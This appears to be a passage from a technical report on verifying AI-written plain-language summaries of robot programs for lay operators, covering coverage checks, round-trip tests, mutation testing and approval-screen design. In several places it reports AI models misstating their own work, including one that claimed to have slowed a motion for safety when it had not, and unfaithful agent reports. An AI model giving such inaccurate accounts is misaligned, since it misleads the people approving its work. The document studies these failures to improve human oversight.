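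Models may also have learned the wrong idea of a good summary. *Precision in Practice* (2026) reports that documentation experts in industry want code summaries to avoid unnecessary detail, including optional parameter values and error codes. This suits programmers, who can look at the code. A summary of the bottle program written this way would leave out the grip force (D) and possibly the response to a failed sensor (A).

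Suppose the prompt is "Explain this robot program in plain English for its operator." This constructed example shows the kind of answer that a model might give:

> The robot checks that the work area is clear and handles any sensor errors. It then finds a bottle, moves above it carefully and grips it, trying again if the grip fails. It carries the bottle to the tray and continues until the tray is full.

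A programmer could defend every sentence in the answer. In programming, "handling" an error means having some code for it, so `clear = True` counts. An operator will take "handling" to mean that the robot does something safe. The answer mentions that the robot repeats its grip, but not that the repeats have no limit (C), and it gives no speed or force. It also omits that the robot checks the area only once (B) and has no step for a missing bottle (F).

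A form asks for these facts one at a time:

```
Describe the robot program for an operator who cannot read code.
Use only the program and the library documentation.
Answer every question, and give the line number or
documentation entry that supports each answer.
If neither contains the answer, write "unknown". Do not guess.
```

1. What is the highest speed, and during which movement?
2. How hard does the gripper close, and what sets that force?
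3. What ends each repeat, and is there a limit?
4. What does the robot do if a check gives the answer "no"?
5. What does the robot do if a sensor reports an error?
6. When does the robot repeat each safety check?
7. What does the robot do if it cannot find an object?
8. What else could affect a person nearby?
```

The answers below are also a constructed example. They assume that the model has read the program and the documentation correctly.

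| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 metre per second, while carrying a bottle. This is four times the speed of the approach. | Lines 9 and 12 |
| 2 | 140 newtons. The program sets no force, so the library's default applies. | Line 10 and the entry for `grip` |
| 3 | Loading ends when the tray is full. Gripping ends when it succeeds. Neither has a limit. | Lines 7 and 10 |
| 4 | If the area is not clear, the robot does not move. | Line 6 |
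| 5 | It treats the area as clear and starts loading. | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 6 | Never. It checks the area once, before the first bottle. | Line 3 |
| 7 | Unknown. The program has no step for this. | Line 8 |
| 8 | If someone reaches in to free a stuck bottle, the gripper may close on their hand. | Lines 3 and 10 |

All six features appear, as expected, because the questions come from a list that already included them. More usefully, a skipped question leaves a visible gap, whereas an omission from a paragraph does not. Answer 8 also combines two features and states the danger to a person, which the fixed rules could not do.

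There is some indirect evidence that specific questions help. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra look for unfaithful claims in agents' reports. On a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms, it scored about 80 out of 100 when simply asked to find any, and 93 when asked to check for particular kinds of fault. This evidence is indirect because the task was to find faults in reports, not to summarise code.

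A form does not prevent intent errors. A model can still answer question 5 based on what a failed check should do rather than what the code does. It can write "It does not start" and cite lines 4 and 5, with no more sign of doubt than before. Software can check that those lines exist and contain the word `SensorError`, but not that they support the answer, and the operator can't check that either. A false answer may even be more convincing in a neat table than in a paragraph.

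Question 8 has the opposite risk. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model too critical of correct code, and an open question about danger can lead the model to look for unlikely ones. If every program comes with a warning about something unlikely, operators will soon stop reading the warnings.

For these reasons, fixed rules should answer questions 1 to 7 wherever they can, since the step list showed they can find all six features in the bottle program. The model can answer question 8, explain why each step is there, and describe any code the rules do not cover. Its sentences should appear under a separate heading so the operator knows a language model wrote them.

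## Testing the summary against the code before anyone reads it

An operator who cannot read code cannot tell whether a summary of a program is true, so somebody has to compare the summary with the code first. The quickest comparison takes a fraction of a second and the slowest take hours of a programmer's time, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones and stop as soon as a summary fails.

### Coverage

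The simplest check needs no language model. Software parses the program into a syntax tree, lists every number, loop, condition and failure branch, and looks for a phrase in the summary that matches each one. The table compares the nine such items in the bottle program with the one-sentence summary, "The robot checks that the area is clear, then puts bottles in the tray until it is full."

| Lines | Item in the code | Matching words |
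|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Failure branch for a sensor error | None (A) |
| 6 | Condition: the area is clear | "checks that the area is clear, then" |
| 7 | Loop until the tray is full | "until it is full" |
| 9 and 11 | 0.10, twice | None |
| 9 and 11 | 0.25, twice | None (E) |
| 10 | Loop until the grip succeeds | None (C) |
| 12 | 1.0 | None (E) |

Seven of the nine items have no match, including A, C and E. The check cannot find D or F in the code because the program specifies no grip force and has no step for a missing bottle. To find them, it needs the library's description, which records that `grip` has a default force of 140 newtons and that `find` can report finding nothing. The software can then add both facts to the list, where they also have no match.

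B still passes because the summary mentions the area check and no item on the list records that the robot makes this check only once. The step list's rule for checks outside a loop would add the missing item.

Matching numbers is easy once the software converts the units, so that 0.25 metres per second also matches "250 millimetres per second". It should also compare the action, since a summary could give the right speed for the wrong movement. Loops and branches are harder to match because people can describe them in many ways. A form with line numbers helps, or a language model can do the matching one item at a time. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a check of this sort for formal statements about programs, in which a model compares the two versions clause by clause, in both directions, instead of giving one overall verdict. Checking from the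 summary back to the code is useful for robots too. If a summary includes "the robot stops when someone comes near", some line of code should match it, but no line in the bottle program does.

A coverage check can find parts of the program that the summary leaves out, but not parts that it describes wrongly. The sentence "The robot stops if the sensor fails" would count as covering the failure branch even though it is false.

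### The round trip

A model that has not seen the original program can write a new one from the summary and the library documentation. Software then runs both programs in the same simulated situations. If they behave differently, the summary may have left out or misstated part of the original.

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) developed this idea in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* as a way of scoring language models. A model describes a piece of code in at most 128 characters, then writes code from the description. Proving that two programs are equivalent is hard, so the researchers run unit tests, which are small programs that check the results for chosen inputs. The score is the average pass rate over several descriptions and the programs rebuilt from them.

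They also measured how well the model did when a note to implement the missing code replaced the description. They call the difference between the two scores the lift. On a set of short Python exercises, Gemini Nano 2 rebuilt 18.9% of the functions with its own descriptions and about 15.2% without them, so the descriptions contributed very little. DeepSeekCoder rebuilt 40.2% with its descriptions and 9.8% without them. These models are long out of date, but the comparison is still worth making in any round-trip test.

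A fresh model given the one-sentence summary of the bottle program would probably write a program that stays still when the area sensor fails. In a simulation with a broken sensor, the original starts loading and the new program does not, which exposes A. Simulating an empty table might expose F in the same way. The test would probably miss D. The summary doesn't mention force, so the new model is likely to write `grip(part)` too, and both programs would grip with 140 newtons.

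A could also go undetected. If the fresh model has the same tendency as the one that wrote the program, its program will also treat a failed sensor as a clear area. The two programs will behave identically, and the summary will pass even though it doesn't mention sensors. Language models learn from much of the same code, so shared tendencies are likely. The lift comparison can reveal them by giving the fresh model only the words "load the tray" and checking which features still appear in its program. Those features are not evidence that the summary is good. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) accordingly treats agreement after a round trip as necessary but not sufficient.

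*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a round trip catches a false description. The researchers wrote 60 textbook programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and gave each one a deliberately wrong description. GPT-4 then rebuilt the code from the description, and software compared the results on five inputs. With one attempt each, the check rejected 39 of the 60 wrong descriptions. It also rejected 11 of the 60 correct ones, mainly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny, so some of the 39 may have been rejected for the same reason.

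A stricter version did better, rejecting 57 of the 60 wrong descriptions. GPT-4 turned each description into a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must guarantee, and Dafny tried to prove this equivalent to the program's original specification. The method only works for programs that already have such a specification, however, and few robot programs do.

Khatib and colleagues decided against using the round trip in their mutation study. They were looking for small changes, such as a different comparison sign, and argued that noise from regenerating the code could hide whether the summary had captured them. The objection is sound, because when the programs differ, the fault may lie in the summary or in the second model's code, and someone has to find out which. Rebuilding the program several times reduces random mistakes but not those that come from shared habits.

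*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reduce false alarms. A model writes tests from a function's documentation, and software runs them on the existing code. If a test fails, the model writes new code from the documentation, and the software runs the same tests on that. The tool reports a mismatch between the documentation and the existing code only if the existing code fails a test that the new code passes. It discards the case if the new code fails a test that the existing code passed.

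The researchers tried this with GPT-4.1-mini on 71 functions whose documentation was known to be wrong and on the 71 corrected versions. The full method found 15 of the mismatches and raised two false alarms. The tests alone found 41 mismatches and raised 27 false alarms. In both of the full method's false alarms, the tests and the fresh code were based on the same wrong assumption about something the documentation left open.

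Kiecker and colleagues accept the missed mismatches because programmers abandon tools that waste their time. For approving robot programs, using the tests alone is better, because a missed mismatch can injure someone, which is worse than a programmer losing some time to a false alarm.

### Mutating one's own programs

Coverage and round-trip checks test one summary at a time, while a mutation test measures the summariser, the model or set of rules that writes the summaries. A programmer follows the method of Khatib and colleagues, making one small change at a time to programs already in use.

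| Change to the bottle program | What the new summary must contain |
|---|---|
| `speed=1.0` becomes `speed=0.5` | 0.5 metres per second on the way to the tray |
| The robot gives up after three failed grips | A limit of three attempts |
| `clear = True` becomes `clear = False` | The robot does not start if the sensor fails |
| The area check moves inside the outer loop | The robot checks before every bottle |
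| `clear` becomes `ok` throughout | The same facts as before |

The last change is harmless and serves as a control. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used harmless rewrites for about a third of its benchmark cases, so that a checker could not score well just by detecting edits.

The programmer then counts the changes that the summaries failed to show. An operator sees only one summary, so a change should count as shown only if the new summary, read alone, states the new fact correctly.

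A run without misses does not prove that the miss rate is zero. If the summariser misses a proportion *p* of changes, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 trials, this gives 4.9%. A summariser that missed one change in twenty would complete 60 trials without a miss about once in 22 attempts. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer without a calculator.

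| Misses | Trials | What the result supports, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | A miss rate of at most about 5% |
| 1 | 60 | A miss rate of at most about 8% |
| 0 | 300 | A miss rate of at most about 1% |
| 22 | 150 | A miss rate between roughly 10% and 21% |

The last row is GPT-5.2's result in Khatib and colleagues' study.

The bottle program needs a rate of about 99.1% per feature. Showing that rate takes about 350 trials without a miss, so even 300 are slightly too few. Software can do much of the testing for numbers, for example by changing a speed and searching the new summary for the new value. A person usually has to judge changes to loops and failure branches.

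The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the programs that operators will have to approve. Three hundred changes to one program mostly measure how well the summariser handles that program. Each kind of change also needs its own count. GPT-5.2 did better on values than on statements, so a test made up of speed changes would have overstated its overall performance. The count has to be restarted whenever the supplier updates the model.

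A good result still leaves some doubt about any particular summary, and it covers only the kinds of change the programmer thought to make.

### Checking recorded runs

Some dangers are not visible in the code. For example, the speed in `move_to("tray", speed=1.0)` may apply only to the gripper, while the elbow swings faster. A recording of the robot's movements, from a simulation or the real arm, shows the elbow's speed.

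RoboEval, the test suite that Hu and colleagues built for service robots, checks the order of a robot's actions. In one task, the robot has to go to Alice's office, ask whether she would like lunch and, if so, tell her to meet in the lobby. If she says yes, the record of the robot's actions must contain the trip to her office, then the question, then the message about the lobby. If she says no, the record must contain the question but no message after it. The researchers wrote these rules in a simplified form of temporal logic, a notation for stating the order in which events must happen.

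Five models available in 2023 each wrote 50 programs for each of 80 requests (16 tasks, each worded five ways). GPT-4 failed all 50 times on only one request, while StarCoder did so on 39. Many failures involved the instruction "Come back and tell me". The programs had not stored the robot's starting place, so the robot reported somewhere else or tried to go to a room that did not exist. Current models should do much better, but these rules can catch this kind of error even when a summary such as "The robot returns and reports the number" would sound right to any reviewer.

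The same method can test a summary. A programmer could turn the bottle program's one-sentence summary into the rule that the arm may move only if the last area check found the area clear. A run with a broken sensor would violate that rule at the first movement. The drawback is that someone has to write rules for every new task.

RoboCritics, the system by Kim and colleagues, runs the same five checks for every task, looking for collisions, excessive speed, pinch points between parts of the arm, movements that use too much of the workspace, and fast movements in the direction the gripper's fingers point, which could spear someone. The software calculates speed by dividing the distance each part of the arm moved between two recorded positions by the time between them. The speed warning begins "Joint speed is higher than the recommended value of 1 m/s", followed by a suggestion to slow down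 the `move_to` actions and a note that this may make the program take longer.

A lay reviewer could understand most of that warning, and it doesn't depend on a language model's assessment of its own code. In a small comparison on three tasks, the researchers put the five rules into GPT-4o's prompt and told it to revise any program that broke them. The model sometimes wrote that it had reduced the speed for safety when the motion was still unsafe. Its programs averaged 6.3 out of 10 for quality, compared with 7.7 when it received warnings from recorded motion. The warnings also led to more rounds of revision, which may explain part of the difference.

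In the study with 18 people, those who had the checks produced higher-scoring programs on two of the three tasks (6.8 against 5.6 for recycling and 6.7 against 5.4 for sorting). On the hardest task, preparing breakfast, the difference could have been due to chance. Kim and colleagues calculated these scores with the same five checks that one group had used to improve its programs, which weakens them as evidence. They did not compare the checks with the judgement of robotics experts. In the earlier comparison, neither method could reliably remove pinch points, where the arm could trap a hand.

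All such warnings describe one run. Schlesinger, Guha and Biswas (2024), in *Creating and Repairing Robot Programs in Open-World Domains*, write out a robot's record as a numbered list with the result of each step. In that style, an ordinary run of the bottle program with one space left in the tray would look like this:

```
1. area_clear() -> yes
2. find("bottle") -> found
3. move_above(bottle) -> success
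4. grip(bottle) -> success
5. move_to("tray") -> success
6. release() -> success
```

Every line is true, but the list has nothing about a failed sensor, a second attempt to grip or an empty table, because none of these occurred during the run. If the motion checks raise no warning, the reviewer learns only that this run stayed within the limits.

Software can record which branches have run, and a programmer can then set up the conditions that make the others run. For the bottle program, these are a broken sensor, a person in the area, a bottle that the gripper cannot pick up, and an empty table. In a larger program, it may be practical to run every branch but not every combination of conditions, since ten independent yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations. A recording of any length also cannot show that a loop would never end.

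### Asking a second model

Asking another language model whether the summary matches the code takes seconds, but someone then has to investigate any mismatches it reports, which takes longer. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) needed 5 to 15 minutes for each function their tool flagged.

DocPrism looks for places where code and its documentation have drifted apart, a problem programmers have had for decades. When simply asked to find inconsistencies in 1,991 functions from 20 well-known projects, Llama 3.1 flagged 90 to 97% of the functions and GPT-4.1 flagged 82 to 91%. Many of the alarms concerned details that the documentation did not mention. DocPrism therefore has the model sort its findings into categories and then discards the omissions. This reduced the share of flagged functions to 17%, and 63% of the remaining alarms were correct.

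A tool designed like DocPrism would throw away the findings that matter most to a lay reviewer, who cannot look up the missing details in the code. It would be better to give the judging model the coverage list and have it look for each item separately.

Kiecker and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1-mini by asking it directly to judge a set of functions, half of which had faulty documentation. The model found 67% of the faults when asked whether the code and documentation were consistent, and 54% when asked whether there was an inconsistency. In both cases, only a little over half of the functions it flagged were actually faulty, which is hardly better than flagging functions at random.

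Models trained specially for this job have much higher reported scores, but they may do less well on real code. *CCISolver* (2025) reports a score of 92.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms, compared with 55.4 for GPT-3.5. A rival detector, C4RLLaMA, scored 90.6 in the same test. The detectors in that test could use information about how the code had changed. Xu and colleagues ran C4RLLaMA on 500 Java functions as they stood in real projects. It flagged all 500, and only about 8% of the alarms the researchers checked were correct.

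Detection also depends on where the fault lies. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026) tested seven models on code and documentation that contradicted each other. Net detection gains were 54.8 to 76.5 percentage points when the documentation was faulty, but only 14.0 to 42.5 points when the code was faulty. For six of the seven models, stated confidence did not help separate the conflicts they found from those they missed.

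This makes intent errors harder to catch. Suppose a summary of the bottle program includes "the robot stops if the sensor fails". The mismatch resembles sensible documentation beside faulty code, a kind of conflict that judging models detect less well.

Amster and colleagues tested a partial remedy on formal specifications. One model describes the specification in English without access to the original requirement, and a second model compares that description with the requirement without access to the specification. They scored the method by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it caught. Across four formal languages, it scored 88 to 93%. A single model given both the requirement and the specification, with the same list of hints, scored 83 to 89%.

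The method caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty specifications when the describing model also saw the requirement. This is the closest available measurement of the effect of showing a summariser the operator's request, and it supports hiding the request. Using two steps had almost no advantage with the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, although in those runs the judge also saw the specification. All the specifications were short, so the results may not carry over to a long robot program.

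If this method were used on a robot program, a fresh model would describe the code without seeing the summary, and the judge would compare that description with the summary. The judge still needs the coverage list, because Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 often overlooked omissions when it compared two descriptions.

### What to do when a check fails

The response should depend on whether the software can establish the missing or contradicted fact from the code, the library or a recording.

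| Result of the check | Response |
|---|---|
| The summary contradicts the code, the library or a recorded run | Block approval, write a new summary and repeat every check on it |
| The summary omits a fact that fixed rules can state exactly, such as a default force | Show the gap: add the fact in fixed wording, marked as an addition |
| The cause is unclear, a value is unknown, or the only evidence is a model's opinion | Block approval and send the program to an expert |

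If a program falls into more than one row, the expert should see it. An alarm from a judging model should go to the expert, not the lay reviewer, who cannot tell whether it is false. A failed mutation test affects more than one program. If a summariser misses changes to failure branches, fixed rules or a programmer should describe those branches in every program until the summariser passes a new test. Nobody should keep repeating a failed check on the same summary until it happens to pass.

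## Presenting the summary so that a non-programmer can find faults

A summary can pass every check and still lead to a wrong approval. The sentence "If the area sensor reports an error, treat the area as clear" describes the bottle program accurately, but an operator who expects the program to work may read past it halfway down a list.

### Judging rules for a robot team

The most direct evidence comes from *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Its 62 participants judged whether sets of rules would guarantee that the blue team won a game of capture the flag. Blue had to reach a flag on a grid and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. The rules limited the routes blue could take and were written in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic that also specifies time periods.

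Suppose the rules require blue to reach the flag within 20 steps and be home within 40. Many routes that obey these rules will win, but the rules are still unsafe because they also allow routes that run into a red player.

Each person judged 30 cases, choosing one of three answers for each: the rules always lead to a win, no route can satisfy them, or they allow a loss. The rules appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree (a branching diagram of conditions). Participants practised first, with feedback, and earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

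Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give about 33%. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it in about 18% of cases (0.18 + 0.82 × ⅓ ≈ 0.45). The format made no significant difference, although participants tended to prefer the English text.

People tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about sound rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that some people stopped checking once they had found one winning route. People were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and the 13 participants who knew formal logic well were highly confident in both cases.

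This is good evidence that putting rules into English does not make them easy to check. It is weaker evidence about a well-made summary, because the English replaced each symbol with words and kept the nesting. The result is closer to "set clear to yes" than to the finished step list for the bottle program. The task was also an unfamiliar game, and someone who rejected unsafe rules for the wrong reason seems to have scored nothing. The 45% is therefore a poor estimate of how well operators would check a summary. The tendency to approve is more likely to carry over, since an operator waiting to start work has more reason to want approval than someone playing a game.

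In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues at the same laboratory then gave 55 people a similar task with only two answers, valid and invalid. To make some participants work harder, the researchers required them to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". This took about twice as long but did not significantly improve accuracy, which was 65% overall, compared with 50% for guessing.

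The lean towards "valid" was not significant this time, but the drawings suggest how people go wrong. When the rules were unsafe, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. They had found real examples of success and taken them as proof that the rules were safe. Three successful simulations of the bottle program would be equally weak proof. One participant had the better method of imagining a robot that was trying to get caught and asking whether the rules would stop it.

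### Why people did better with database queries

People using the step lists from STEPS got 86% of their finished database tasks right, but they knew the question the query had to answer and could compare each step with it. They could also see the query's result and rewrite a step that looked wrong. The people judging the game had a map and a goal, but they were judging rules that did not come from their own requests and that they could not change.

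Nobody has tested these differences separately. Seeing results is probably not the main one, because showing the data after each step made SQLucid's users faster but hardly more accurate, and Hurley and colleagues gained little from having people produce example routes. The ability to edit may matter more, since a person can try a correction and see whether it helps.

The kind of question probably matters too. Checking a query means comparing one step with one part of a request, while checking safety rules means searching every possible situation for a single bad one. The bottle program requires both. An operator can easily compare "puts bottles in the tray" with what they asked for, but finding out whether anyone could get hurt on any run is more like the game. With a good screen, the operator doesn't have to do that search, because the screen lists each failure and what the robot does next.

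Even then, people miss a lot. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied ten marketing and sales professionals with no programming background, who were in nearly the same position as a lay reviewer. The participants read plain-language accounts of data analyses that a language model had coded. The researchers corrected the accounts by hand to make them faithful. They also warned the participants in every task that the AI often made mistakes, had them restate its method in their own words, and offered a bonus to the three best performers.

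The ten people did not catch any flaw consistently, and all of them missed some that could have led to bad decisions. They noticed faulty logic more often than missing steps, which suggests that reviewers could also miss feature F, the lack of instructions for what to do if the robot finds no bottle. They also failed to use what they knew. For example, most did not notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although anyone in marketing knows that holidays affect sales.

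Virk and Liu then gave 18 other people the accounts as clearly separated steps. This helped people notice one fairly obvious flaw, which was that the AI had tested only $1,000 when it had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200. Eight of nine people noticed it, compared with five of ten who had read ordinary paragraphs. When each step also included two alternative methods, only four of nine noticed. The separate steps made little difference to most other flaws. The groups were tiny, but the results suggest that a clear layout helps people see simple faults and that extra technical material can distract them.

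### Well-written explanations

Good prose can make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations raised confidence in an AI's answers without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice and then saw an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a text explanation, people without AI experience switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with AI experience.

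A sensible-looking process can have the same effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a technology company judged answers that an AI agent had found on the web. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a text that linked each claim to a screenshot, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between formats, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but they are a reason not to rely on the favourable opinions that Cocobo's users had of their flowcharts.

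Asking operators which screen they like best is a poor way to choose one. Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Better Software Explanations*, found that 17 users were more satisfied with explanations written with a language model's help than with explanations written without it. But they did not measure whether anyone could find a fault, and they cite earlier research in which people preferred incorrect answers because they were well written.

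For the bottle program, the main risk is the reasons that a language model adds. A sentence such as "The robot approaches slowly to avoid knocking the bottle over" makes the whole program sound careful. Such sentences belong below the exceptions, so that they cannot influence how the reader judges the failed sensor.

### How people read "when", "while" and "until"

Ambiguous words such as "if" and "when" can also hide a fault. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2023), in *Language and Temporal Aspects*, asked 11 Italians with no programming experience to complete everyday rules, such as closing a window when it rains, and to explain their choice of words. The participants took "as soon as" to mean an instant and "while" to mean a stretch of time. "As long as" also meant a stretch of time, but drew attention to its end. "If" and "when" could mean either an instant or a stretch of time. One man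 first said that "when" meant the moment somebody starts talking, and later that it meant something lasting.

The study was small, and the English words are translations, but this is the confusion behind feature B. "If the area is clear, load the tray" could mean that the area has to be clear at the start or throughout, and the program checks only at the start. "While the area is clear" would be worse, because the reader would expect the robot to stop if somebody walked in.

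"Until" has a different problem. In the temporal logic that Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied, "x until y" requires y to happen eventually. The bottle program's "until the grip succeeds" does not guarantee that the grip will ever succeed. Siu and colleagues, summarising the 2022 work, note that even students and researchers trained in such logic misread "until". There seems to be no test of how machine operators read it.

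A reader may also assume that the robot will stop the moment the event occurs. The bottle program checks whether the tray is full only before it fetches each bottle. If a colleague fills the last space in the tray by hand while the arm is carrying a bottle, the arm will still bring that bottle to the full tray.

These replacements avoid the problem by stating when the robot checks. They are suggestions that nobody has tested.

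| Wording | What a reader may assume | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "If the area is clear, load the tray." | The area has to stay clear | "The robot checks the area once, then fills the whole tray without checking again." |
| "Load bottles until the tray is full." | The robot stops as soon as the tray is full | "Before fetching each bottle, the robot checks whether the tray is full." |
| "Repeat until the grip succeeds." | The grip will succeed | "The robot keeps trying to grip the bottle, even if it never succeeds." |

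Word order may matter too. Participants often preferred the condition first, but for safety rules, such as keeping headlights on, almost all wanted the action first. "The robot starts loading even if the area sensor has failed" follows that preference and puts the movement where a hurried reader will see it.

### Repeated requests for approval

Operators who approve programs every day may stop reading the screen. Most of the evidence comes from software agents, which ask permission before they run commands or change files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026),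 software practitioners said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review, warns that constant requests make users more likely to ignore warnings.

None of this shows how many more faults people miss on the fiftieth request than on the first. A frozen robot program needs approval only once, so an operator should see far fewer requests than a programmer does. Frequent requests will become a problem again if a developer sends every small revision for approval separately.

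The content of the request makes a measurable difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny actions by software agents. In one example, a user wants to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice details into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

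Each volunteer used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's own instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
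| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The effect of rearranging them is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Every stated consequence was correct, so the study does not show whether people would catch a wrong one. Hossain and colleagues warn that real faults will be much rarer than one in two.

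Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 robot programs are faulty and that operators do as well as the volunteers with the best screen. They would stop about 15 of the 20 faulty programs and about 139 of the 980 sound ones, so about nine out of ten rejections would be false alarms. Operators who see that pattern, and managers who pay for the lost time, will probably start to approve programs more readily.

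### A screen for the bottle program

The screen below applies this evidence to the bottle program and begins with the operator's request.

```
YOU ASKED
"Load the tray with bottles, but only while nobody is near the robot."

For a robot that loads bottles, the summary can list four behaviors for the reviewer to check first. The robot starts loading even if the area sensor has failed. It checks the area only once, before the first bottle. It keeps trying to grip a bottle, with no limit on attempts. If someone reaches in to free a stuck bottle, the program will not stop the robot, and the gripper may close on their hand.

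The highest grip force is 140 newtons, the weight of about 14 litres of water. The program does not set this force, so the library's default applies. The highest speed is 1.0 metre per second while carrying a bottle, which is four times as fast as the approach.

NOT HANDLED
- The program has no instructions for when it finds no bottle.

In a normal run, the robot checks whether the tray is full before it fetches each bottle. It picks up a bottle, carries it to the tray and lets go.

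QUESTIONS
1. What does the robot do if the area sensor fails?
   [Stays still]  [Starts loading]  [Sounds an alarm]  [I can't tell]
2. Could anybody be in the area at that moment?
   [Yes]  [No]  [I don't know]
3. How often does the robot check the area while it fills the tray?
   [All the time]  [Before each bottle]  [Once]  [I can't tell]
4. Do people walk into the area during loading?
   [Yes]  [No]  [I don't know]
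5. Is the tray standing where the robot will put the bottles?
   [Yes]  [No]  [I don't know]
```

The fixed rules that produce the step list can also produce nearly all of this, but a person or a language model has to write the sentence about reaching in, and an expert should check it. The "Normal run" section comes late because it describes what the operator already expects.

Comparisons need care. Comparing the carrying speed to a slow walk would make a metal arm sound gentle. Comparing it to the approach speed is more useful because the operator can watch the approach in the simulation. The water comparison gives a sense of the force but does not show whether the grip would injure a finger.

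The screen has no Approve button. Software can check the answers to questions 1 and 3 against the code. If the operator wrongly answers "Stays still" to question 1, the screen can highlight the relevant sentence and repeat the question with the choices reordered. After a second wrong answer, someone should explain the program in person.

However, an operator can answer correctly and still miss a fault. The people in Virk and Liu's study had put the AI's method into their own words and still missed its flaws. Question 2 therefore asks about the operator's own workplace. An operator who answers "Starts loading" and then "Yes" has supplied the facts that make feature A dangerous, without having to decide whether the program is safe. The software can send the program to an expert whenever it receives both answers.

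Another version would ask the operator what the robot should do if the sensor fails, and only then show what it is programmed to do. The software would compare the operator's answer with the code. This might make operators less inclined to approve the program, because they would have nothing to agree with yet. Siu and colleagues propose a similar method, in which people choose the correct set of rules from several instead of accepting or rejecting one, but they did not test it.

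*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest working system. It translates Python into structured English, mostly by fixed rules. A language model then picks out lines that may not match the request and asks the user a specific question about each one. The share of correct programs rose from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and the tasks. However, in most of these tests a language model with access to the correct program played the user. Only eight people took part in the main user study, four of them with little programming experience.

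The number of questions also needs a limit. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about nine questions for an ordinary task but 86 for a complicated financial one. Between a third and a half of the questions led to no change in the code. An operator who had to answer 86 questions would soon start clicking without reading.

Researchers have tested some parts of the bottle screen in other settings, but nobody has tested the whole screen or tried it with robot programs.

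| Part of the screen | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The operator's own request, the exact actions and their combined consequence | Hossain and colleagues tested these together on software agents, and unsafe approvals fell. The separate effect of the consequence is uncertain. |
| Short, separate statements | Virk and Liu found that separate steps helped with one obvious flaw but made little difference to most others. |
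| Specific questions | Yuan and colleagues tested questions about suspicious lines of ordinary code, mostly with simulated users. |
| A "Not handled" section | Indirect. People overlook missing steps, and a participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* praised the list format for showing what the agent could not find. |
| Exceptions before the normal run | Inference |
| Familiar comparisons beside numbers | Inference |
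| Questions in place of an Approve button | Inference |

### What the operator can judge and what needs an expert

A good description reveals only some faults. Yuan and colleagues examined bugs in code written by two recent models. Experienced programmers judged that 156 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 191 bugs and 169 of Claude Opus 4.7's 203 could be recognised from the English description. For most of these, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough. The rest usually required knowledge of the programming language or the library, such as what a function does with a particular value.

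The 82% and 83% figures are an upper limit for lay reviewers, because programmers decided what was recognisable. They also come from ordinary software, where a description seldom involves a physical force. An operator can understand the phrase "140 newtons" without knowing whether that is too much force.

A lay reviewer can judge whether the robot handles the right object and puts it in the right place, and whether people come near the robot. An expert who knows the robot and its safety controller should check the forces, speeds and failure branches. The operator can still supply facts that the expert needs.

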